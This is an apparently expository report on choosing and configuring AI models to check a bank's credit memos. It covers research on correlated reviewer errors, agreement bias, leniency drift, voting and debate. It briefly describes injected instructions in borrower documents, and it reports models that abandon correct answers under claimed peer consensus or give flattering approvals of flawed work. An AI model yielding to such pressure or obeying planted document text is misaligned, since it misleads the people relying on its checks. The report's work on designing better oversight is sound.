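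Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to questions from a set of 8,707. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Some of those higher scores were deserved, because capable judges resemble accurate models. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for all nine. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and Llama 51 percent on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

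The judges had only their own knowledge, so a judge could not detect a false belief it shared with the model under review. A checker with the borrower's annual report in its context has better evidence, so shared beliefs may matter less. Kim, Garg and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, but the models they studied are now old, so their results don't show whether the trend has continued.

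*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) replies to Kim, Garg and colleagues that the amount of excess agreement between models depends on how much agreement one would expect by chance. When its statistical baseline allowed some questions to be harder than others, the estimated excess correlation shrank considerably or reversed. Eckhardt and Lee's point applies here too, since models can fail together because the questions are hard, even if the models are not especially alike. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for that when it compares models' wrong answers.

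An error that both models miss is equally harmful to the credit officer whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the models miss it because they are closely related, replacing one of them should help. If they miss it because it is hard for any model to catch, the desk needs a better source or a different kind of check.

Evidence is mixed on whether the checker should come from a different developer. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models tended to err in the same direction on the same estimation questions, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than the rest. Even in Kim, Garg and colleagues' data, sharing a company added only a few points to an already high rate of agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers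 with high confidence, and that all four models tested got six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. There were only 12 shared errors, so the match between their wrong answers could be due to chance. Even so, a credit officer shouldn't treat agreement between two companies' models as proof that a figure is right.

### An experiment with a second reviewer

All of these studies had models answer or grade test questions. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, comes closer to the desk's problem by having models look for errors in longer texts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean, ten each of computer code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Song then had five errors planted in each text, 150 in total: one factual error, one internal contradiction, one failure to consider the context of use, one weakness in recovering from problems, and one missing function.

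Song compared ten ways of reviewing the texts, running each one three times per text, for 900 sessions in all. In four of the ten, Claude reviewed its own work: in the same conversation, in a second pass through that conversation, as a separate agent that saw the text and the original request, or in a fresh session with only the text. The other six used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

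A fresh session helped Claude little, if at all. F1 averaged 28.6 percent in a fresh session and 27.1 percent in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The fresh reviewer also could not see the original request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a new session. An earlier preprint by Song reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions, but its test used only the first of three runs, in which the fresh reviews did unusually well. Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation reduced F1 to 21.7 percent, the only result that differed significantly from the fresh session's.

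GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at about 32 percent with or without the request, but it was not significantly better than a fresh Claude review. Song also compared several pairs of reviews in which every reviewer saw only the text. One GPT-5.4 session failed, so the comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews covers 29 texts and 145 errors.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh Claude reviews | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
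| One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| Two GPT-5.4 reviews | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |
| One of each, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 | 56.6% |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more errors than the two Claude reviews, a significant difference (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). It found 4.1 points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, but the 95 percent confidence interval (−2.1 to 10.3) includes zero. The experiment therefore does not show that mixing models helped, because GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer.

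The counts support the suspicion that much of the mixed pair's advantage came from replacing a weak second review with a strong one. One GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews found together. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so any pair of them includes a review that found 37 or fewer.

The same counts give the correlation between the two models' misses. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Claude therefore missed 62.7 percent and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3 percent. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed 35.9 percent of the errors, but they both missed 65 of 150, or 43.3 percent. Rearranging the formula gives

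ρ = (0.433 − 0.359) / √(0.627 × 0.373 × 0.573 × 0.427) ≈ 0.31

If the two models' misses had been unrelated, the pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. The models, which came from different companies, were far from identical, but they still tended to miss the same errors. Across all the runs, Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46 percent of their findings, compared with 52 percent for two fresh Claude sessions and 59 percent for two GPT-5.4 sessions. Using a different model seems to have made the reviews differ somewhat more, although Song notes that differences in how many errors each reviewer found can also lower the overlap.

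On the tutorials, every condition with an outside model had a higher F1 (30.1 to 42.1 percent) than every condition with Claude (17.4 to 24.5 percent). On code, however, a fresh Claude review had the highest F1, at 40.7 percent. A credit memo is more like a tutorial than like code, which favours an outside reviewer, but Song did not test these differences for significance.

Even the best reviewers found few omissions. Fresh Claude reviews found 19 percent of the missing functions and 48 percent of the factual errors, while GPT-5.4 found 21 percent and 58 percent. A missing function differs from a missing covenant, but given this result, the bank has little reason to expect a second review to replace a rule that requires every covenant to appear.

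Using a cheaper reviewer or adding another review helped little. Gemini 2.5 Flash found only 20 to 24 percent of the errors and had no clear advantage over Claude reviewing itself in the original conversation. Adding a Gemini 2.5 Pro review to the mixed pair raised the share of errors found from 56.7 to 58.0 percent.

#### How far to trust the result

Song, the sole author, planned, ran and analysed the whole experiment. The errors were artificial, and according to the run logs, Claude planted them. Nobody independently reviewed the list of errors or checked by hand whether the program had matched findings to errors correctly. A finding that cited the right line could count as a success even if it described a different problem. A real defect that was not on the list counted as a false alarm.

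Claude may have been at a disadvantage because the matching program looked for Korean keywords. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews were in English, while the other reviews were mostly in Korean. Song excluded one run of Claude's same-conversation reviews because 92 percent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the data files. Song could not check the remaining Claude records against the model's original output. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files, and there is no record of which files it could access, although none of its findings mentioned the answer files.

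Song also tried the comparison on published data from 2024, with 649 incorrect model responses. A mixed pair found 0.5 percentage points more of them than two reviews by the model that wrote the responses, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The models and the task were different, so Song treats this as neither a replication nor a contradiction. In a small test on 12 news articles, adding Claude's reviews to GPT-5.4's raised the share of the 43 errors found from 76.7 to 86.0 percent, but it also doubled the number of reviews from three to six.

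The experiment is good evidence that a capable outside reviewer can find errors the original model misses, but weak evidence that the reviewer has to be a different model, because each outside model differed from Claude in both training and ability. Separating the effects of training and ability would require several models of similar ability, each reviewing both its own work and the others'.

### What should guide the choice

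The most useful figure for comparing candidates is the share of the first checker's misses that each one catches. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 43 percent of all the errors, but only 29 of the 94 that Claude had missed, or 31 percent. A bank that relied on the 43 percent figure would overestimate how much the second review adds. Knowing who developed a candidate can't replace this comparison either.

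A second checker's ability and its difference from the first both affect the result, and either can outweigh the other. Suppose the desk's first checker misses 30 percent of errors, and the bank has three candidates for a second.

| Candidate | Misses on its own | Correlation with the first checker | Errors both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and similar | 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Weaker but different | 45% | 0.1 | 15.8% |
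| Much weaker but different | 60% | 0.1 | 20.2% |

The weaker but different model is the best choice here, but only up to a point. A model that misses 60 percent of errors is too weak for its independence to compensate. More capable models have been found to make more similar mistakes, but two of them can still miss fewer errors together than two weaker models. If two checkers each improved from missing 30 percent of errors to missing 20 percent, while the correlation between their misses rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the share that both missed would fall from 15.3 to 12.0 percent. A bank therefore shouldn't choose an old or weak model just to have a different one.

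False alarms also belong in the comparison. The desk's earlier checker finds 12 of the week's 16 wrong claims and raises eight false alarms. If the bank adds a second checker with the same record, and their misses have a correlation of 0.31, as in Song's experiment, the second checker would find about two more wrong claims and could add as many as eight false alarms. At five minutes each, clearing them could take up to 40 minutes a week. That is worth the time if one of the two errors could change a lending decision, but not if both are misspelled names. In Song's experiment, only 28 to 32 percent of the findings from Claude's fresh reviews and GPT-5.4's reviews matched a planted error, so the bank could have many more false alarms to clear.

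Some false alarms come from gaps in the outside model's knowledge. Song classified 9.4 percent of the outside models' false alarms this way, using unvalidated keywords. In most of these, the outside model claimed that a feature or tool of the original model did not exist. A checker at the desk might similarly reject a recent accounting rule or a newly formed subsidiary because its training data did not include them. Giving the checker the relevant document would let it look them up.

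For a single review of the memo's reasoning, the evidence favours the most capable model the bank can afford over a cheap one from another developer. If there is money for two reviews, a capable model from a different developer is a sensible choice for the second, since it did at least as well as the alternatives in Song's experiment. The bank should ask vendors which model each product runs on, because two products may use the same one. It should also repeat the comparison when either model changes, since the old correlation may no longer hold.

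A third model is usually a poor use of the remaining money. Comparing the memo with source documents and written rules can catch errors that are hard for any model to detect from the memo alone.

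## Deciding what the checker may see

Whichever model the bank chooses, someone also has to decide what goes into the checker's context. The checker needs more than the memo to look up the $16 million EBITDA figure, but if it reads the extraction component's explanation of the figure, it may judge that explanation instead of looking up the number.

### Four levels of isolation

The desk could show the checker none of the pipeline's work, all of it, or something in between. The table lists the options from most to least isolated and shows how a checker might handle the wrong EBITDA figure, which should be $12 million.

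| What the checker sees | How it could catch the error | How it could miss the error |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and a question | It reads $12 million in the annual report, and a program finds the mismatch | It reads the wrong column too |
| The finished memo | It notices a conflict with another passage, such as one on falling profits | It confirms that 48 divided by 16 is 3.0 |
| The memo and its stated reasons | It follows the page reference and reads the column heading | It accepts a plausible reason for using the figure |
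| The whole conversation | It sees in the log that the extraction component misread the order of the columns | It relies on an earlier message that the figures are correct |

A checker that sees only the sources and a question cannot copy the pipeline's answer. But someone has to choose the questions beforehand, and the checker cannot comment on the memo's reasoning. It can also make mistakes, so a mismatch shows only that at least one of the two answers is wrong.

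A checker that sees the finished memo can look for contradictions and gaps that nobody thought to ask about, but it can't reliably check facts from the text alone. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes using fresh sessions to review the paper's own draft. One session found 15 errors, including conflicts between the abstract and the tables. It missed that seven of the paper's 15 references had wrong or invented author names. Only a separate session focused on verifying the references found those errors.

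Stated reasons can help or mislead the checker. A page reference lets the checker go straight to the right table. An argument, such as a comment that $16 million "reflects normal trading", can lead the checker to consider whether the explanation sounds sensible. The overtime deduction in Liu's synthetic loan memo also came with a sensible-sounding reason.

The whole conversation holds the most information, including requirements that never reached the memo, but it is long. Song puts a typical production session at more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), against about 5,000 for reviewing the finished text. At the desk, the extra tokens would probably include several statements that EBITDA is $16 million.

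These levels concern only the pipeline's own work. The desk should give the checker the annual report at every level, because without it even a suspicious checker cannot find the correct figure.

The checker also needs the rules that determine what counts as an error. Suppose the bank requires figures from the latest audited year. A checker without that rule could find the previous year's $16 million in the report and accept it.

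The desk can give the checker the rule without the producer's reasoning. *AutoResearch* (2026), a design for automated scientific research, does this with a critic that starts from a fresh context and receives the hypothesis, the research plan, the experimental results and the evaluation criteria, but not the reasoning of the agent that did the work. Work that does not pass goes back for diagnosis, revision or another run.

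### Fresh sessions and original conversations

*Cross-Context Review* tested how much the producer's conversation affects a reviewer. It used the same 30 Korean texts and 150 planted errors as Song's later comparison of models, described in the previous section. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the texts, reviewed each one three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

| What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
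|---|---|---|---|
| The text only, in a fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The text and the original request, in a fresh session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The whole conversation and its own first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

In Song's corrected analysis, the text-only review did significantly better than only one alternative, the repeated review in the original conversation (p = 0.004). Its difference from the fresh review that included the request fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). If the desk wants a second review from the same model, a new session is better than the original conversation.

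Even the result for second looks varied between runs. In the first run, the fresh review's F1 was 37.2 percent, against 18.7 percent for the repeated review, but in the third run both scored about 24 percent. The reviews also differed in language, which may explain part of the gap.

The experiment offers only weak evidence on whether isolated reviewers lack necessary requirements. Errors that depended on the intended setting were the hardest to find. Reviewers with the whole conversation found 18 percent of them and those with only the text found 13 percent, which fits the concern, but reviewers with the text and the original request found only 9 percent. In the later comparison of models, withholding the request raised F1 by two to three points for two weaker reviewers and made almost no difference to the strongest. Song did not test the differences in either comparison.

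A request describes what to write but may omit what would make the result wrong. The desk should therefore give its checker specific rules, such as which year's accounts to use, but not the instructions it gave the other components.

### The pull of an answer already in view

A separate model in a fresh session can still be too quick to approve. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether AI agents had completed about 1,300 tasks on websites, desktop computers and a simulated robot. Some models detected only half of the failures because they tended to approve flawed work, which Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. The bias persisted across 28 ways of wording and structuring the judge's instructions, and when the agent and the judge ran on different models. It was stronger when the agent was more capable than its judge, so pairing a strong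 memo writer with a weaker checker is risky.

Judges of mathematical reasoning seem to have a similar weakness. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges tend to confirm a solution's final answer without checking the steps that lead to it.

A wrong answer in the context can also affect a model's own attempt at the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, either alone or with one or two wrong solutions that the models had to verify before answering. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. On one set of competition problems, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B solved 51.9 percent when given the problems alone and 17.5 percent when also given one wrong solution to each.

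Stronger models were much less affected. With one wrong draft, the changes in GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Pro's scores on four sets of competition problems ranged from a one-point gain to a six-point loss. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be more resistant.

For the open models, labelling the draft as wrong usually didn't remove the effect. In a number puzzle whose solutions have a measurable structure, answers written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers written without it. Cheng and colleagues measured how well models solve a problem again, which is closer to repairing a memo than to checking one. When the desk sends an extraction table back for repair, it should probably rerun the component without the rejected table in its context. But correct drafts generally improved the answers, so withholding every draft would lose that benefit.

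#### Passing the first answer to a second agent

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested a setup closer to the desk's. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 118 questions about small data tables. The tables were correct, but the first relevant result the agent received from its software tools could be wrong. In some versions, a second agent then worked on the same question and gave the final answer.

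| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent | 89% |
| Second agent, without the first answer | 100% |
| Second agent, with the first answer and an instruction to check it | 90% |
| The same, with a checklist for both agents | 97% |

The program that scored the answers may have created much of the gap, so these results are weaker evidence for hiding the first answer than they seem. Two people also scored 20 of the tasks by hand. They found that the second agent succeeded on all 20 without the first answer, on all 20 with the first answer and the instruction to check it, and on 19 when it also had the checklist. When the agent had the instruction but no checklist, the program had counted only 80 percent of those tasks as correct.

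Tao and Yin also tested agents on 24 tasks, with two attempts at each, by giving them correct evidence after a wrong start. Agents that continued from the record of the wrong start recovered in 47 of 48 attempts, and agents that started again without it recovered in all 48. Seeing the earlier mistake made little difference once agents had good evidence and an answer they could look up.

That may explain why these studies differ so much. A checker that has to find last year's EBITDA in the annual report can get it right even if the memo gives a wrong figure. It has less evidence to check against when it judges whether the market analysis is too optimistic, so isolation probably matters more for that kind of judgment.

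#### Overturning correct answers

A checker that has seen the draft can also disagree too often. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) describes two models that each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed the answers and justifications of a third model, which had answered 786 correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 errors but changed 122 correct answers to wrong ones, leaving 762 correct. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 errors and changed 66 correct answers to wrong ones, leaving 813 correct.

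Haiku therefore did worse with the draft than without it, and worse than the draft itself, while GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better with the draft. Bui and Mai open with this example, so it may be an unusually clear case. Still, the bank can't predict from a model's score without a draft how it will do with one. The bank should test each candidate with the same context the checker will have at the desk.

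### Extra rounds and earlier repairs

A reviewer could also ask the producer questions and then review the work again. Song (2026) tested this on the same 30 texts in *More Rounds, More Noise*. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each text in a fresh session, and in three of the four arrangements another fresh session reviewed it again. The answers came from a separate session that played the author but had not seen the original conversation.

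| Arrangement | Planted errors found per text, out of five | False alarms per text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Second review of the text alone | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |
| Second review with the first reviewer's questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Second review with the questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |

With the questions and answers, the two reviews together found 15 percent more errors than one review but raised 62 percent more false alarms. The second round added about nine false alarms for each new error. If each took five minutes to clear, the desk would spend about 45 minutes on false alarms for every extra error it found. That is worthwhile if the error is a missed covenant. But the desk's memos have fewer errors than Song's texts, so it would probably get more false alarms per extra error.

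The conversation also distracted the reviewer. In the second round of one pilot case, three of the reviewer's four new findings were criticisms of the author's answers instead of the text. Telling the reviewer to leave the answers alone reduced false alarms only from 11.4 to 10.5.

Song's conclusion that the best number of rounds is exactly one is too strong, because F1 gives a missed error and a false alarm equal weight. The scoring also counted repeated reports of the same error against a review, although a program could merge them. Without the duplicates, one review still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. Its F1, calculated from the averages, is about 0.41, compared with about 0.37 for the version with questions and answers.

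A checker may also carry over history from memos it has already checked and repaired. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three open-weight models (which anyone can download) check mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct, so every error the models reported was a false alarm. Before the task, the context contained either a completed check and repair of a different problem or an unrelated exchange of similar length. In all 15 combinations of the three models and five wordings of the instructions, the false alarm rate was lower after the check and repair than after the unrelated exchange, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points.

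Fewer false alarms could mean that a checker has become better at recognising errors, or that it has become more reluctant to report them. Mazaheri and Mazaheri separated the two by also testing the models on faulty solutions. They used two standard measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here *H* is the share of faulty solutions that the checker flags, and *F* is the share of correct ones that it flags. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the checker is better at telling faulty solutions from correct ones, and a higher c means it flags solutions less readily.

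When the earlier repair was in view, Ministral-3-14B's *H* fell from 96.9 to 95.7 percent and its *F* fell from 69.1 to 62.6 percent. This left d′ almost unchanged (1.37 to 1.40) but raised c from −1.18 to −1.02, which means the model mainly became more lenient. c rose in all 15 combinations, and no change in d′ was significant, although the test for d′ was less sensitive.

Leniency helped here because Ministral raised so many false alarms. A manual check of 50 found that 41 were simply wrong. The desk's checker has much less to gain, because it raises only eight false alarms a week. A shift of the same size would be enough to remove about 64 a week from 984 correct claims, and would miss an extra error about once in five weeks.

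Two of the models had far fewer false alarms at the start when they could reason at length before answering. Earlier repair work still made them more lenient, but their overall accuracy no longer improved. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded two further models because those models barely responded to changes in the instructions. On one of them, false alarms rose slightly. The effect may not be universal, but it might give the last memo of the week an easier check than the first. The desk can avoid this by starting a new context for each memo.

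### Judging before seeing more

Forensic scientists have a method that offers some of the benefits of both isolation and context. An examiner who compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's clear print may begin to see the suspect's features in the smudge. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, 2015) proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first analyses the crime-scene print alone and records the findings and a level of confidence. The examiner sees the suspect's print only after that, and the procedure limits how far the first findings may change.

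An expanded version also sets the order in which experts see other information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that they should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. Information irrelevant to the task stays hidden throughout.

There is substantial evidence that context biases examiners. In an early experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgements after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14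 forensic disciplines.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant information lowers a forensic examiner's threshold for declaring a match. Even a small change in the threshold can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. The paper presents the model in response to some forensic scientists' objection that context makes decisions more accurate. The model supports hiding irrelevant information, but it doesn't settle how to handle context the examiner needs.

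These findings show that context changes judgements, but not that examiners who follow the unmasking procedure make fewer mistakes. Wider use of the procedure doesn't show that either. According to *Biased and Biasing*, examiners at the FBI's laboratory wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, and the laboratory later put more emphasis on a linear approach, partly because of an official finding about circular reasoning. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for using the expanded version in casework.

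More direct evidence supports a similar method for AI checkers. Andrade and colleagues showed a model only the task and the opening screen, and asked it to describe what successful work would look like. The model then judged the agent's work against that description. This raised failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. The parallel with forensic science is loose, because the model first recorded expectations rather than a finding from evidence, but both methods make the checker commit to something before it sees the conclusion.

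The credit desk could adopt the procedure in four steps:

1. The checker receives the annual report, the existing loan agreements and the bank's rules. It records last year's EBITDA, the debt after the new loan and every covenant, with page references and a level of confidence.
2. A program saves these answers so that nobody can change them unnoticed.
3. The checker receives the memo and lists every difference from its own answers.
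4. The checker receives the memo's stated reasons. It may withdraw an objection only if it cites a document or rule that resolves the difference.

In the case of the wrong EBITDA figure, the checker would record $12 million at the first step and find $16 million in the memo at the third. A comment about normal trading would come too late to affect how the checker read the report, and would not be enough to justify withdrawing the objection. The first step could also reveal the missing covenant, because the checker looks for covenants before it sees a memo that doesn't mention any.

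This takes more model calls than a single review, and the desk would not need it for all 50 claims in a memo. It makes most sense for the few figures and conditions that determine the risk grade.

### When the producer and the checker share a bad source

Isolation can't help if the document itself is wrong. Suppose the bank's file contains a draft or altered copy of the annual report that wrongly gives last year's EBITDA as $16 million. The extraction component and the checker would both read $16 million, even if neither had seen the other's work. Their misses on this error would have a correlation of 1, whichever companies developed the models.

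Tao and Yin show that a second check can fail completely when it relies on the same source as the first. Agents that received clean evidence at the second stage recovered in 95 of 96 attempts. When all the relevant evidence was wrong, no agents recovered, whether they continued from the earlier record (48 agents) or started again (48 agents).

In a larger experiment, both the first tool result and later ones could be wrong. Among 1,572 runs, the scoring program found 101 in which an agent made a fresh check and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of these, every relevant follow-up check had returned false information.

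The desk therefore has to arrange independent sources separately from independent checkers. For the figures that decide the loan, it could get the audited accounts directly from the auditor or a public registry and compare them with the borrower's copy. A rougher test is to check the bank's own records of payments into the borrower's accounts, which won't reproduce EBITDA but might show that $16 million is implausible.

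The stored documents need protection too. The desk can record where each file came from, restrict who may replace it, and keep a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file changes. The fingerprint shows only that the file has not changed since the bank stored it, not that it was correct when it arrived. A document may also contain text that a model mistakes for an instruction, and a checker that reads the same document could make the same mistake as the producer. Software that controls the pipeline should therefore treat borrowers' files only as evidence and ignore any instructions in them.

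Two documents may draw on the same source. An industry report may repeat the EBITDA figure from the company's own presentation, and a credit rating may be based on the same accounts. Before the desk counts a second document as confirmation, someone has to find out where its figure came from.

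## Combining several analyses and handling disagreement

Several analyses of the same loan can reach different recommendations even when all of them start from sound documents. The desk then has to combine them into one memo. It can count votes, average estimates, let the models discuss the case, or give some of them a veto.

### Counting votes

The French mathematician Condorcet made the classical case for voting in 1785. Suppose several analysts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem says that a majority is then more likely to be right than a single analyst, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With three analysts who are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

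0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time, and a majority of five would be right 94.2 percent of the time. The theorem also implies that voting lowers accuracy when each analyst is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 percent of the time, and a larger group does worse still.

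Independence is the condition that usually fails. Suppose three quarters of the questions are easy, and each analyst gets 95 percent of them right. The rest are misleading, and each analyst gets only 35 percent of those right. Each analyst's overall accuracy is still 80 percent, but voting now improves on it very little.

| Analysts voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, a quarter of questions misleading |
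|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.8% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 75.0% |

A very large group does worse than one analyst, because it gets nearly every misleading question wrong.

A test on Colombian law shows how far real models are from Condorcet's conditions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 percent correctly, compared with 84.3 percent for a majority vote of all 15. The models averaged about 75 percent. If each had been right that often and their errors had been unrelated, the vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time. Instead, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

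Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models in the study by Manrique and colleagues, so it would help a bank that did not know which model was best. Their conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong. A bank that has tested its models on similar work should use the best one instead of letting weaker models outvote it.

At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right on 98.7 percent of four-option questions. The figure is therefore little evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group "knows" the answer. Two of the hardest questions also concerned a resolution that nobody had given the models, and voting can't make up for a missing document, whether it is a resolution or a loan agreement.

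Overturning the majority vote in the right cases might still improve accuracy. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), which covers six test sets, three agents split two to one on 39.1 percent of the questions, and the minority was right in 25.5 percent of those splits. A language model that decided when to overturn the majority lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points. A classifier trained on records of earlier debates raised it by 1.7 points, out of a possible 10. The desk has no set of loans with known right answers for training a classifier, so it would probably have to use a language model as the judge, the method that lowered accuracy.

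### Averaging estimates

Some of the desk's questions ask for a number, such as next year's EBITDA. Averaging several estimates removes errors that point in different directions, but it leaves any error that all the estimates share. For a team of *N* answers from one model, the expected squared error of the average is

μ² + A + B/N

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, A measures how much its average error varies from question to question, and B measures how much its answers to the same question vary. A larger team reduces only the last term.

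*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* estimates these terms from 2.51 million answers by 15 open-weight models. The models made rough estimates of quantities ranging from very small to extremely large. For the median model, A made up 90.6 percent of the error variance (A + B). By the standard formula for correlated samples, 30 answers were therefore equivalent to about 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.1, independent ones. Teams of 30 reduced error by a median of 1.7 percent relative to a single answer. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent if the answers to each question had scattered evenly around the truth.

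Mixing models helped somewhat more. A team of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6 percent less error than teams of copies of each one. But as with Colombian law, no mixture beat the most accurate model.

These were small models that answered from memory without extended reasoning, so the exact figures won't carry over to a bank's models. But averaging still doesn't remove an error that every forecast shares. If five forecasts of the packaging manufacturer's EBITDA all wrongly assume that demand is growing, their average will be too high by whatever that assumption adds, and close agreement among them would not be a reason to trust it.

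### Letting the models discuss the case

In a typical debate, each model answers alone, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and then a vote or a judge decides the final answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) reviews the evidence for debate. In an early study, several copies of one model debated and gave better factual and arithmetic answers than a single call to that model. Another study found gains from discussion among models of different families. A third compared debate with asking one model repeatedly, using the same amount of computing for both. Debate scored 1.3 points higher, a difference within the study's margin of uncertainty.

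The review also suggests that many of the gains from debate probably come from the vote on the models' first answers. When researchers separated this vote from the discussion that followed, the vote accounted for most of the improvement. Debate should therefore be compared with a simple vote that uses the same amount of compute, which it often fails to beat.

In the estimation experiment, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93 percent but changed the error that the answers shared by less than 1 percent. Models that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much, and their answers spread further apart.

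#### Agreement on the answer but not the reasons

Models that give the same answer may still give conflicting reasons for it. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give three different explanations of how the drug works, which can't all be true.

Wang and Yang tested how debate affects such differences. They had three agents answer about 1,000 medical questions from two test sets, then read each other's answers and revise once. A program compared the reasoning of agents that chose the same answer. On the set with more open-ended reasoning, contradictions fell from 14.4 to 5.4 percent of the matched steps, but the similarity of the reasoning also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769. Similarity fell less on the other set, and accuracy hardly changed on either. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion,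 because the agents seem to agree more while their reasoning becomes less similar.

The evidence for the illusion is mixed. The comparison excludes open-ended questions with no majority answer, and their share rose from 5.6 percent to 14.2 percent after the debate. If they all counted as contradictions, debate would appear to have increased contradictions instead of reducing them. Less similar reasoning also isn't always bad, because two analysts who reach the same conclusion by separate sound routes support it better than two who repeat one argument. The share of the experts' key points that the agents' reasoning covered was 8.6 percentage points lower after debate than in independent answers, which is a clearer sign of damage.

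Wang and Yang also tried a stricter format in which each agent had to make one specific claim at a time, name the fact that supported it, and say whether it agreed with particular claims by the others. This recovered 5.4 of the 8.6 points and made conflicts easier to see. Among the 50 correct answers with the least similar reasoning, the number that rested on contradictory facts rose from 1 to 15. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower than after ordinary debate, though this may be chance. The format is useful for comparing reasons, but nothing suggests that it produces more correct answers.

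#### Pressure from the majority

Models may also drop a correct answer because others disagree. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested an especially weak form of pressure, in which a model was told that its peers had reached a consensus but exchanged no messages with them. In 22,500 runs on three sets of tasks, this alone made leading models put in less effort or adopt the wrong answer. Some worked out the right answer and then gave the one attributed to the group. The first opinion listed had the most influence, and the effect was stronger among models of the same family. A reviewer's instructions should therefore never include a sentence such as "the other four analyses support approval".

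In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents that yielded to a majority still represented their original premise internally. The desk can't see that in their text, so it has to record each agent's judgement before that agent learns the majority view.

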